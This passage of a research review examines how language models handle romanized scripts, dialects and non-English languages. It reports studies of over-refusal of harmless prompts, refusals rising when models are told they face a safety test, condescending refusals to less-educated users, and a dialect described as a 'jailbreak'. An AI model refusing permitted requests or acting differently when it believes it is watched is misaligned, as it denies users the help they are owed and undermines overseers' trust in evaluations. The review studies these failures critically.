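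The same model answered every question in standard Arabic, though it was asked only 20 comprehension questions in standard Arabic, compared with 50 in Iraqi Arabic. The Iraqi Arabic refusals were policy refusals in the strict sense, so confusion over definitions can't explain them. They show that dialect can trigger over-refusal in a recent model, but because the questions were in Arabic script, they don't show whether romanization can.

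### Indian languages in native script

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers had translated the prompts from English, using each language's native script. The 500 included 125 harmless prompts, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. GPT-4o labeled each reply safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

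Mistral-7B refused 77 of the 125 harmless prompts in Punjabi (61.6%), 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6% in Hindi and between 21.6% and 26.4% in five other languages, and Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu. GPT-4o Mini and Grok-3 had the lowest rates. Mistral-7B's Punjabi rate is the highest of 120 combinations of model and language, so Punjabi speakers should not usually expect a rate that high.

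Many of Mistral-7B's refusals may reflect poor knowledge of the languages. The judge was instructed to label correct answers to harmless questions as safe, but only 12.9% of Mistral-7B's replies to all prompts got that label, or about 64 of the 500 replies in an average language. Even if all 64 answered harmless questions, the model would have answered only about half of the harmless questions correctly. The same calculation for Qwen1.5-7B gives at most 18%. Models that answer so few easy questions probably don't understand many of them, and the judge could easily have counted a reply such as "I can't answer that" as a refusal.

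GPT-4o's labels are also less reliable in some languages. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.60 in Punjabi and 0.69 in Hindi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri do not report refusal rates for the original English prompts, so the results can't show how much changing the language added to the refusal rate.

In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (October 2026), Garg, Mitra and colleagues gave four open models 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages in native script. The models were Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M.

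The researchers examined whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. In the ordinary condition, each prompt followed the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant." In the test condition, the researchers added a note that this was a formal safety evaluation and that reviewers were scoring the replies. The table shows refusal rates averaged across the four models.

| Language | Ordinary condition | Told it was a test |
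|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Hindi | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Bengali | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Tamil | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| Telugu | 9.0% | 10.9% |
| Kannada | 9.7% | 16.5% |
| Average of the five Indian languages | 6.9% | 11.3% |

Every model refused more harmless prompts in every Indian language than in English, in both conditions. The highest refusal rate was 25.5%, for Gemma-3-27B in Kannada in the test condition, up from 14.5% in the ordinary condition.

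Poor understanding may explain some of the gap in the ordinary condition. The judge counted any reply without substantive help as a refusal, which would include many failures to understand. The Indian-language versions of the harmless prompts were also machine translations, so some may have been unclear.

The Telugu refusal rates may also be too high. A native speaker reviewed 320 of the judge's labels for harmful and harmless prompts and disagreed with 68. In all 68 cases, the judge had labeled a reply a refusal, but the reviewer thought the model had complied. In the other four Indian languages, reviewers agreed with more than 92% of the labels, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

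The increase in the test condition is harder to explain by poor understanding, because the requests did not change. The extra text alone doesn't seem to explain it either, since a note stating only that the company was logging replies to improve its service raised refusals of harmless prompts by an average of 0.4 points across the six languages, compared with 3.9 points for the test note. At least some of these refusals therefore seem to come from caution. The test note increased refusals more in Indian languages (4.5 points) than in English (1.1 points). If the model recognizes a test of over-refusal, the test may also overstate how often people encounter over-refusal in ordinary use.

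*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, counts only refusals made on safety grounds. Its harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones, so they are harder than everyday requests. Before this training, the open model Olmo refused 44.8% of them in Arabic and 44.3% in Bengali. Apertus, another open model, refused 7.5% and 5.2%, and a Llama model refused 7.1% and 20.8%. Misunderstanding is therefore not the only cause of over-refusal outside English, and how often it happens depends heavily on the model.

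*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports an average refusal rate of 9.8% for harmless prompts in languages with less training data. It measures these refusals separately from refusals of harmful prompts because a model that follows instructions poorly could otherwise seem to have a problem specific to safety.

Neither IndicSafe nor the study by Garg and colleagues contains romanized text, so neither can show whether Latin letters would raise or lower these rates. Garg and colleagues found that models can refuse more harmless requests when only the language changes, so a similar effect in romanized Hindi is plausible. A model might refuse romanized Hindi more often than Devanagari because it understands it less well, or less often if its caution depends on something specific to native script. Romanizing Garg and colleagues' 200 harmless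 prompts and running them again would help settle the question, if the spelling resembled what people type.

### A counterexample in Swahili

A model can refuse more often in English than in another language. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete 4,900 sentences about social groups in English and in machine-translated Swahili. Each sentence combined a description of a group with one of 50 neutral templates, such as "[group] is known for". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

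Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person". These figures match 30, 20 and 15 of the 169 refusals, and they can't be shares of 50 templates, which would be even whole percentages. If they are shares of all refusals, GPT-5.2 refused 60%, 40% and 30% of the templates for these groups, so its over-refusal in English was much more concentrated than the reported rates suggest.

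Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's refusals depended on English words rather than on the meaning of the sentences. The results fit this explanation, but others are possible. Some Swahili translations were wrong or unnatural, which may have made sensitive descriptions harder to recognize. The paper explains how the researchers labeled stereotypes and sentiment but not how they identified refusals, and a search for English phrases would miss refusals in Swahili. Some people might prefer a model to decline to complete a sentence such as "A Black person tends to...", since almost any completion would generalize about a race. The absence of refusals in Swahili therefore doesn't necessarily mean better service.

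Im and colleagues also found that models refused less often in most of the other languages they tested than in English. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 0.44% of the hateful posts in Chinese, while Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of those in Spanish. The posts differed from language to language, so these figures do not isolate the effect of language.

These results are consistent with the higher refusal rates in Indian languages if refusals have more than one cause. Translating a request removes any English word that triggers a refusal, but it can also make the request harder for the model to interpret. Hinglish could have both problems, because it mixes some English words with Hindi that the model may interpret less well.

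A programmer might ask "Python process ko kill kaise karun?", meaning "How do I kill a Python process?" If a model gave too much weight to *kill*, it might treat this routine question as dangerous. Mazumder and colleagues found that encoders give more weight to the English words in Hinglish sentences, which makes this plausible. Nobody seems to have tested whether assistants make this mistake.

### Writing style and stated identity

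An assistant might also treat people differently because of who they seem to be. Hinglish, like the sentence "I grew up in India", suggests something about the writer's background. If refusals depend on that background, rewriting the message in standard English might not help someone whose background is clear from other information.

An early test of this idea, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The researchers varied the education, English proficiency and country of origin stated in the biographies, and counted a refusal whenever the model did not choose an answer.

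Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the time for less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.61% without a user biography. The refusal rate did not rise for GPT-4 (0.03% for these users and 0.19% without a biography) or Llama 3 8B (1.83% and 1.95%).

Claude gave many of its refusals for reasons other than policy. In one example, it declined to answer because the question's terms seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village, although it could answer the same question for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reviewed the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

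The biographies may exaggerate the effect, since a language model wrote most of them and they partly rely on caricature. The study shows that an explicit description of a user can affect whether a model answers, but all the questions were in ordinary English, so it doesn't show that the user's own writing has the same effect.

Haq and Saldías tried to separate the effect of a user's stated identity from the effect of dialect. In some conditions, the user said in standard English that he was a white, Black or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others, the user gave no profile and gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Each condition used the same 2,201 sentence fragments. The flagged replies in this table include requests for clarification as well as policy refusals.

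| Condition | Flagged replies | Policy refusals |
|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 28.9% | 7 |
| States that he is white | 20.7% | 15 |
| States that he is Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 |
| No profile, African American English | 5.4% | 3 |
| No profile, standard English | 4.5% | 5 |
| No profile, Singlish | 0.8% | 2 |

The prompts with the Black and white profiles differed by a single word, so the difference of about 8 points between them is good evidence that stated identity affected this model's replies. But even the white profile drew far more flagged replies than the standard English prompt without a profile, so much of the increase seems to come from including any profile, or from the other wording that came with it.

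Haq and Saldías argue that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that nearly eliminates refusals, but their results don't support this for African American English. Requests in that dialect were refused much less often than requests with the Black profile, but slightly more often than standard English requests without a profile, which are the fairer comparison for writing style. The refusal rate did fall with Singlish, from 4.5% to 0.8%, but each condition used only one instruction, so the exact wording could be responsible. For example, the Singlish instruction uses "answer" where the standard one uses "response", which may have made the task clearer.

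The dialect cues were also limited, because the researchers wrote them with help from a language model and changed only the instruction, leaving the fragment in standard English. A second model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused, so all the refusal results come from Gemma. On this evidence, stating an identity had a much larger effect than writing in African American English on whether Gemma completed the task. There were too few policy refusals to tell whether either one affected how Gemma applied its safety rules.

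People who write in Hinglish or Arabizi rarely introduce themselves before asking a question, but according to both studies, assistants can now reuse personal details from earlier conversations. An assistant might therefore have a user's nationality or education stored when it receives a new message in Hinglish. Testing whether the profile and the language have a combined effect would require sending the same harmless requests in English and Hinglish, each with and without a remembered profile, and counting policy refusals separately from requests for clarification.

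## The language and script of the reply

An assistant that understands a request and agrees to answer it still has to choose a language, script and register for the reply. These four replies to the loan request ("Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?") all correctly tell the writer to provide proof of income and an ID.

| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Everyday Hinglish | Aapko income proof aur ID deni hogi. |
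| English | You'll have to provide proof of income and an ID. |
| Devanagari | आपको इनकम प्रूफ और आईडी देनी होगी। |
| Stiff, formal Hindi | Aapko aay evam pehchaan ke pramaan prastut karne honge. |

The English reply is little use to someone who knows the word *loan* but can't follow an English sentence. The Devanagari reply has the same words as the Hinglish one, but some Hindi speakers read Devanagari slowly or not at all. The last reply is in the right language and script, but its vocabulary is formal, like that of a government notice, and a reader who doesn't know *aay* ("income") could miss the main point. All four replies would get full marks on a test that checks only for the correct information.

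Some communities use Latin letters as their usual script rather than as a shortcut. *Konkani LLM* (2026) includes instructions for an assistant that serves Goan Catholics, who write Konkani in Latin letters. The instructions require that script and forbid Devanagari.

Grammar can also make a reply sound translated. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of a menstrual-health chatbot, gives the example "Yeh kaam easy hai" ("This task is easy"), an Urdu sentence with one English word. Reversing the pattern gives "This kaam is asaan", an English sentence with two Urdu words. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, native speakers rated machine-written mixed text as significantly more natural when it kept the grammar of the non-English language.

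### Replies in English

Das and colleagues measured how often models lapsed into English on Indi-RomCoM, their benchmark of romanized requests that mix English with Indian languages. They call the measure the register defection rate:

register defection rate = number of replies more than 70% English / number of replies

A language-identification program labels the language of each word in a reply. The Hinglish reply in the table above has three English words out of seven (43%), so it would not count as a defection.

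| Model | Average | 25% level | 50% level | 75% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Sarvam-30B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.9% | 31.4% | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.5% | 39.2% | 44.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 48.3% | 53.7% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In pilot tests, all the models defaulted to English unless the prompt included an instruction to match the input's language and script. Every prompt in the main test had that instruction, but people rarely write one, so they may get English replies more often than these rates suggest.

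However, many of the replies counted as defections may have matched the prompt well. Outside the toxicity task, about three-quarters of the replaceable words were still in English even at the heaviest level of mixing, so a reply with the same mix would be more than 70% English and count as a defection. The sample prompts also give the task instructions in English, and three of the seven tasks ask only for a number, which isn't specific to any language.

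If this flaw explained most of the defections, defection rates should fall as the prompts contain less English. For Claude and Gemini, the rates rise by about 10 points, so some of these replies probably did switch into English.

The low rates are also hard to interpret. A reply in Devanagari contains no English, so it passes this test even when the user wrote in Latin letters. Das and colleagues conclude that only the models trained for Indian languages kept to the mixed style, but Airavata's 16.5% could be partly due to replies in Devanagari.

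There is a similar doubt about Llama-3.1-8B's 99.7%. In a separate table on models with extra training, where the rate is 99.9%, the paper counts a reply as English if more than 70% of its tokens use basic Latin characters. Good romanized Hindi would also pass that test. If the main results use the same test, Llama's score might show only that it wrote in Latin letters.

### Replies in the wrong script

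*The Invisible Gap* tests script more directly. Its researchers took 142 English questions and answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and had four models rewrite each pair in romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The prompt required Latin letters and asked for English words where they would make the text easier to read. This table shows how many of the 142 answers in each language failed in one of two ways.

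| Model | Failure | Hindi | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Non-Latin script | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | English unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Non-Latin script | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | English unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Non-Latin script | 8 | 24 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Non-Latin script | 0 | 0 | 0 |
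| Qwen3.5-35B | English unchanged | 3 | 16 | 19 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash used non-Latin script in 16.9% of its Telugu answers, sometimes for whole paragraphs. Sometimes the script belonged to a different language from the one it was writing in. One Telugu answer contained a Russian word, and one Kannada answer contained the Telugu word for "yes". A single non-Latin letter counts as a failure, so not all of these answers were unreadable. GPT-5.5's two flagged Kannada answers contained only 21 non-Latin characters in total.

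Qwen3.5-35B never produced native script, but it often returned the English answer unchanged. In 13 cases it repeated a word or phrase until it reached its length limit.

It is unclear how often Qwen replied to Kannada prompts in English. The table lists 19 exact copies, or 13.4% of the answers, while a looser threshold of 90% shared words gives 16.2% and the discussion of the human ratings gives 30%. English was also the right choice for a few prompts, such as requests to correct English grammar. Using the looser threshold, the researchers count 51 English answers from Qwen across the three languages and consider 41 of them failures.

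The two strongest models rarely made either mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 used non-Latin script in 8 of 426 answers (1.9%) and GPT-5.5 in 2 (0.5%). Gemini 2.5 Flash is several versions behind Google's current models, so its rate probably doesn't reflect what people get now.

Script leakage also affects people who write in native script. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) reports Latin, Devanagari, Cyrillic and East Asian characters in Urdu text written by language models, sometimes within a single word. A model can apparently get the content right but the script wrong, which is consistent with the experiment where Gurgurov and colleagues made a model switch its replies from Latin letters to Devanagari.

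The main limitation of *The Invisible Gap* is that the models rewrote finished English answers instead of answering questions. A model could easily fail by copying the English answer in its prompt. A model that gets a question in romanized Telugu has no English answer to copy, though it might still reply in English, and it also has to work out what the person wants. The failure rates therefore don't show how often a Telugu speaker would get a reply in the wrong language or script in an ordinary conversation.

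### Why copied English got a perfect score

The researchers scored the answers with BGE-M3, a model that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning. They compared the vector of each rewritten answer with that of the English original, using cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the vector of the English answer and v is the vector of the model's version. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, as they do when a model returns the English unchanged. Qwen's copied answers in the Telugu test got this score, while its genuine romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Answers with whole paragraphs in native script still scored between 0.80 and 0.84, because their meaning was close to the original.

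BERTScore, a second measure that compares texts token by token, had the same problem. Across Qwen's answers, BERTScore correlated at 0.955 with the share of words that matched the English original, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Even an empty answer scored about 0.42.

To correct for this, the researchers gave a score of 0 to any answer that was empty, copied exactly from the English, stuck in a loop or partly in non-Latin script. This catches the clearest failures, but an answer that changes one word of the English can still get a nearly perfect score. One native speaker described a Kannada answer from GPT-5.5 as "almost English".

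The researchers also overstate the effect of scoring failed answers as zero. They write that leaving these answers out would raise Gemini's Telugu average from 0.630 to about 0.82, making it indistinguishable from GPT-5.5's 0.794. But Gemini had 25 failed answers in Telugu, so the average of the other 117 is 0.630 × 142/117, or about 0.76. Gemini would still rank below GPT-5.5, although the gap would shrink from 0.16 to 0.03.

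The general lesson is more reliable than this example. Similarity to an English reference can help show whether an answer kept its meaning, but only after a separate check that the answer is in the right language and script. Using another language model to grade the answers may not help much. Claude Opus 4.8's grades typically differed from native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12, and it gave one Gemini answer 10.4 where the native speaker gave 3.

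### What native speakers thought

Three native speakers, one for each language, rated 72 of the answers for naturalness, grammar, word choice, register and usability.

| Model | Native speakers' rating (out of 12) | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.73 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.30 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.91 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.48 | 0.641 |

*The Invisible Gap* reports a "357× underestimation" of the difference in quality between GPT-5.5 and Claude. This figure is 1.43 rating points divided by 0.004 units of cosine similarity, and it has no real meaning because the units differ. If the raters had scored out of 120 instead of 12, the same judgments would have given about 3,570. The same calculation for Claude and Gemini gives about 4.

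The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude is also uncertain. The 72 ratings average only 18 per model, and the researchers chose many of the answers because they had failed or because the two automatic measures disagreed, so the sampled answers may have been more difficult for some models than for others. Each language had only one rater, so a model's weaknesses cannot be separated from that rater's taste. The paper also states that Claude wrote the most natural prose, but the raters gave Claude 2.05 out of 3 for naturalness and GPT-5.5 2.49.

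Qwen's much lower rating is more convincing because it fits the copied and looping answers. The raters also described some of Gemini's answers in all three languages as too formal, a problem that similarity scores miss. In Hindi, for example, Gemini used *saanskritik mahatva* ("cultural importance"), a phrase few people would type in a casual chat.

### Whether an assistant should match the user

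An assistant could avoid many of these problems by replying the way the user writes, but not everyone wants that. The most detailed evidence on people's preferences is about African American English, so it applies to Hinglish and Arabizi only by analogy.

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how AI systems should write in seven situations, including help with work, customer service and text-message autocomplete. For each, they could choose mainstream American English, African American English, automatic matching, a setting to switch between the two, or no preference. Mainstream English and the setting were the most popular choices overall. People preferred mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. An assistant therefore can't determine how someone wants it to reply from the way they write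 alone.

Imitating a user's dialect can turn into caricature. Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate passages in which a model or a real person continued an interview or a tweet. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), raters gave GPT-4o mini's interview passages 1.18 for containing features of African American English, compared with 0.18 for the real speakers. On average, they did not find the models' writing mocking or offensive, except for Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real continuations. One rater strongly agreed that a passage by another model, Mixtral, which included "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", made fun of Black speakers.

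These ratings may be better than an ordinary chatbot would get, because the prompts included authentic examples of the dialect. The models were also continuing another person's words, and the same style might seem more offensive in a chatbot's own replies.

Training a model to match its users can also make it overuse dialect. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, found that chat models usually answer African American English in Standard English but can produce the dialect on request. They then trained a small open model to prefer replies in African American English and Singlish. With enough examples it began to match users, but its Singlish replies contained up to 9.5 times as many of the trained dialect features as the users' own messages. The model also used dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

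Kou and colleagues got better results by also training the model against excessive or unwanted dialect. Its Singlish replies then used dialect features at 0.79 times the users' rate, and it almost never used dialect with people who wrote in Standard English. However, it still used some dialect when people explicitly asked for Standard English, which is a more serious fault than failing to match how they write.

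Matching the user's script automatically has other drawbacks. Some Arabic speakers surveyed by Keleg and colleagues found Arabizi useful only when they had no Arabic keyboard, and people like them may prefer to read Arabic script. Matching could also make answers less accurate, since GPT-4 did better on romanized Nepali questions in Sharma and colleagues' test when it answered in Devanagari.

But replying in mainstream English by default disadvantages Hinglish writers more than it does speakers of African American English, who can nearly always read the reply. Someone who writes in romanized Hindi may not be able to read English, and would then need a reply in their own language to understand the answer at all. Their message is usually the best available evidence of what they can read.

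Some studies also suggest that people like chatbots that mix languages, provided the mixing is done well. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which multilingual users preferred such chatbots and rated them as more natural than ones that used a single language. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people generally enjoyed doing a map task with a bot that mixed Spanish and English predictably. When the mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork", they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

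Asking users what they prefer would respect the differences that Sandoval and colleagues found, and Kou and colleagues argue that speakers of a dialect should decide whether a model uses it. But asking before every answer would be tiresome, and a permanent setting would not suit people who change languages as they go. Bush and colleagues observed 42 students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use four languages. The students mostly wrote to a chatbot in English, but the share of messages in Spanish or the local creole rose from 15% in a conversation about university to 24% in one about food and culture. They often changed language from one message to the next but rarely mixed languages within a message.

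A user's choice of language may also reflect low expectations of the assistant. Bush and colleagues cite a study in which people avoided languages they did not expect a system to handle. An assistant that always matches the user's language will keep replying in English to such users when they would rather use another language, so it would help if the assistant occasionally mentioned that other languages and scripts are available.

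On balance, an assistant has strong reason to match the user's language and script, but much weaker reason to match their spelling and slang. The woman who asked "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" should probably get an answer in romanized Hindi with a few common English words, unless she asks for something else. The assistant doesn't need to copy her *krna* or *ky ni*, since fuller spellings are easier to read and copying her shortcuts could come across as mockery.

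## Chatbots and reward models tested on dialects of English

Comparing dialects of English keeps both the language and the script the same. If a chatbot answers "Is this jacket machine washable?" but not "This jacket machine washable?", the cause must be grammar, spelling or whatever the model associates with people who write that way. The results apply to Hinglish and Arabizi only by analogy, but researchers have tested English dialects on systems where romanized text remains almost untested, including a widely used commercial chatbot and the reward models used to train assistants.

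### Amazon's shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, the chatbot that answers shoppers' questions in Amazon's US app. They took example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean, and used a rule-based program, Multi-VALUE, to rewrite them in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They kept the standard versions as a sixth variety. They then made every version less formal in steps, removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, then adding typos. This gave 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of variety and formality.

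The researchers entered the prompts by hand and checked each reply for two faults. A reply was *unsure* if it asked for clarification or claimed not to have the information. It was *incorrect* if it contained a factual error or, for a question about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product's page. Compared with standard English, Rufus gave significantly more incorrect replies to African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and significantly more unsure replies to Indian and Singaporean English.

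The clearest failure involved the verb "to be", which African American and Singaporean English often omit. Rufus answered 6 of 108 product questions incorrectly when they included the verb (6%), but 25 of 36 otherwise identical questions when they omitted it (69%). It searched for other products instead of answering. It may have treated the questions as searches because wording like "this jacket machine washable" resembles the keywords people type into a shop's search box.

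These 144 prompts probably come from only six questions, each in 24 versions, so the exact rates could change with other questions, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Error rates were highest for dialect prompts that also contained typos. In one case, a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", and Rufus described their "vintage aesthetic". Unfamiliar grammar gives a model less context for working out a mistyped word. Among prompts with typos, however, only Singaporean English had significantly more incorrect replies than standard English. With 30 prompts per combination, the audit could easily have missed moderate differences for the other varieties.

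Native speakers had checked Multi-VALUE's output for four of the five dialects but not for Singaporean English, so some of the poor results for that dialect may come from unnatural prompts. Multi-VALUE also left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, so the lack of a significant gap for that variety is weak evidence of equal service.

Harvey and colleagues also built a rough copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and instructions posted online as Rufus's own. On 1,620 prompts, the copy, like Rufus, expressed uncertainty more often when the text was in dialect, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Amazon's model. The copy and Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express uncertainty, but two chatbots that rarely express it would agree that often anyway.

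### Newer models and other tasks

Amazon may have fixed the missing-verb problem since the audit, but newer models still have trouble with dialect. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight models reasoning problems that speakers of African American English had rewritten from standard English. Every model family, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the rewritten problems.

Across nine smaller models, the dialect versions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Translating the problems into other languages or adding random typing errors lowered it by at most 1.2 points, even though one kind of error deleted about 15% of the letters.

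Yang also tested whether tokenization caused the accuracy gap. African American English took only 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English, and the gap remained when the nine models received the text one character at a time, widening in five and narrowing in four. How a tokenizer splits a message therefore can't explain much of the gap, although it may have affected what the models learned during training.

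*Lost in the Request* (2026) reports that email agents, which act on a user's behalf, also did worse on dialect requests in all three benchmarks tested, even when they had retrieved the right information. The requests used dialect features wherever the grammar allowed, which the researchers describe as a deliberate worst case, so performance would probably drop less on real requests.

### How a reward model shapes an assistant

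Some of these gaps could begin in training. A reward model learns to score replies from pairs in which someone has marked the better one. A common method converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Developers adjust the model until its predictions fit people's choices, then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. In a related method, direct preference optimization, developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the marked pairs.

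A reward model affects service mainly through how it ranks different replies to the same message. An assistant would learn to give a worse reply if the reward model ranked it above a better one. If the reward model instead scored every reply to a dialect speaker one point lower, the ranking would stay the same and the assistant would learn much the same behavior.

### Reward models and African American English

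Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how well 17 reward models rank replies in African American English, which they call African American Language. They used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has one better and one worse reply. Rule-based programs rewrote the prompts and both replies, changing the grammar first and then the spelling to reflect pronunciation. A model was correct if it gave the better reply the higher score. These are the results for six of the models.

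| Reward model | Accuracy, standard English | Change in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 89% | −4 points |
| OffsetBias-8B | 88% | −5 points |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 82% | −7 points |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 80% | −7 points |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79% | −2 points |
| Matter-7B | 71% | −1 point |

All 17 models were less accurate on the dialect versions, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. The average drop was 4 percentage points, or about one extra wrong choice in every 25.

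Some of the wrong choices involved safety. Matter-7B preferred a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred a reply that gave the PIN as "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another model made the opposite mistake with a question about where to have a sick dog put down, preferring a sympathetic answer when the replies were in standard English but a flat refusal when they were in dialect. The question was the same both times, so only the wording of the replies can have changed the choice.

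In the accuracy test, Mire and colleagues rewrote both the prompts and the replies in African American English, but chat models usually answer that dialect in standard English. A more realistic test would pair dialect prompts with standard replies, and they do not report accuracy for that combination. The 4-point drop could therefore come mostly from dialect in the replies, which few users would see.

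The researchers also compared the scores that each text received in its two versions. They measured the difference with Cohen's d:

d = average difference between paired scores / standard deviation of the differences

All 17 reward models scored the standard English version of the benchmark replies higher, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). They also preferred a standard English reply when the prompt was in African American English. Training an assistant on these scores would push it toward standard English regardless of how the user writes.

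Results differed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets. Six models significantly preferred standard English, nine significantly preferred African American English, and two showed no clear preference. The tweets had no prompts, which is unusual input for a reward model. But the rule-based versions were also unusual, and one includes an instruction to "uploat" some test results, a spelling few people would type. The models may have been penalizing odd text as much as dialect.

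Yang's newer test makes a general penalty look less likely. It changed only the dialect of each reasoning problem and kept the correct answer the same. Eight of the ten reward models showed a significant preference for one dialect, but which one depended on the task. On average, they favored standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning. The effects were small, at 0.25 or below. However, Yang compared scores across different prompts, so the experiment does not show whether the models would correctly rank two replies to a dialect speaker.

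### Whether biased scores lead to worse service

For reward models to cause worse service, they would have to misrank replies to dialect speakers under realistic conditions. The assistant would also have to see enough of these cases in training to learn from them, or carry over what it learned from other prompts. The resulting answers would then have to be less useful, not just written in standard English. No study has demonstrated this whole sequence, and neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained an assistant on the scores they measured.

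Dialect is also rare in the public training data. Kou and colleagues found dialect features in only 0.81% of the prompts in one open preference dataset and 0.64% in another. When they trained a small model, dialect examples detectably changed its replies if they made up 33% of the preference data, but not if they made up 14%. That experiment concerned the style of the replies, but it suggests that a few misranked dialect pairs would not change an assistant much.

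In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked for the training stage at which a dialect gap appears. They gave models transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to name the word. Before any assistant training, models were right about 5% to 8% of the time, and the dialects differed by about 1 percentage point. Afterward, the gap was as large as 17.1 points.

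Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies. In one case, this stage raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian English and 20.3 for Indian English. Preference training changed the results much less. But the untrained models failed almost every time, so their scores could not differ much between dialects. They may already have understood American English better without being able to use that understanding in the game.

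Ryan and colleagues also found a reward model that, on average, rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States, but the assistant trained on its scores did not appear to have the same bias. Opinions about countries differ from understanding a dialect, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an assistant picks up every bias in its reward model.

### Continuing a dialect in standard English

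A model can also serve someone badly by changing their voice when it completes or edits their writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets in African American English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and back, and three native speakers checked 2,000 of the results.

The researchers split each tweet in two, showed a model the first part and asked it to choose between a continuation in dialect and one in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole dataset, Phi-3 chose standard English after a dialect opening 70% of the time, Phi-4 60%, Mistral 57% and Llama 55%. DeepSeek was evenly split, and Gemma chose dialect more often.

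These results depend heavily on where the researchers cut the tweets. With a different split, Phi-4 chose the dialect continuation 60% of the time instead of 40%, which reverses its apparent preference. The researchers explain that the standard continuation can then repeat or omit words where the two parts meet, so models avoid it for reasons unrelated to dialect. They rely more on a measure based on the probabilities that a model gives to the two continuations:

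LP = [log P(S | s) − log P(A | s)] + [log P(S | a) − log P(A | a)]

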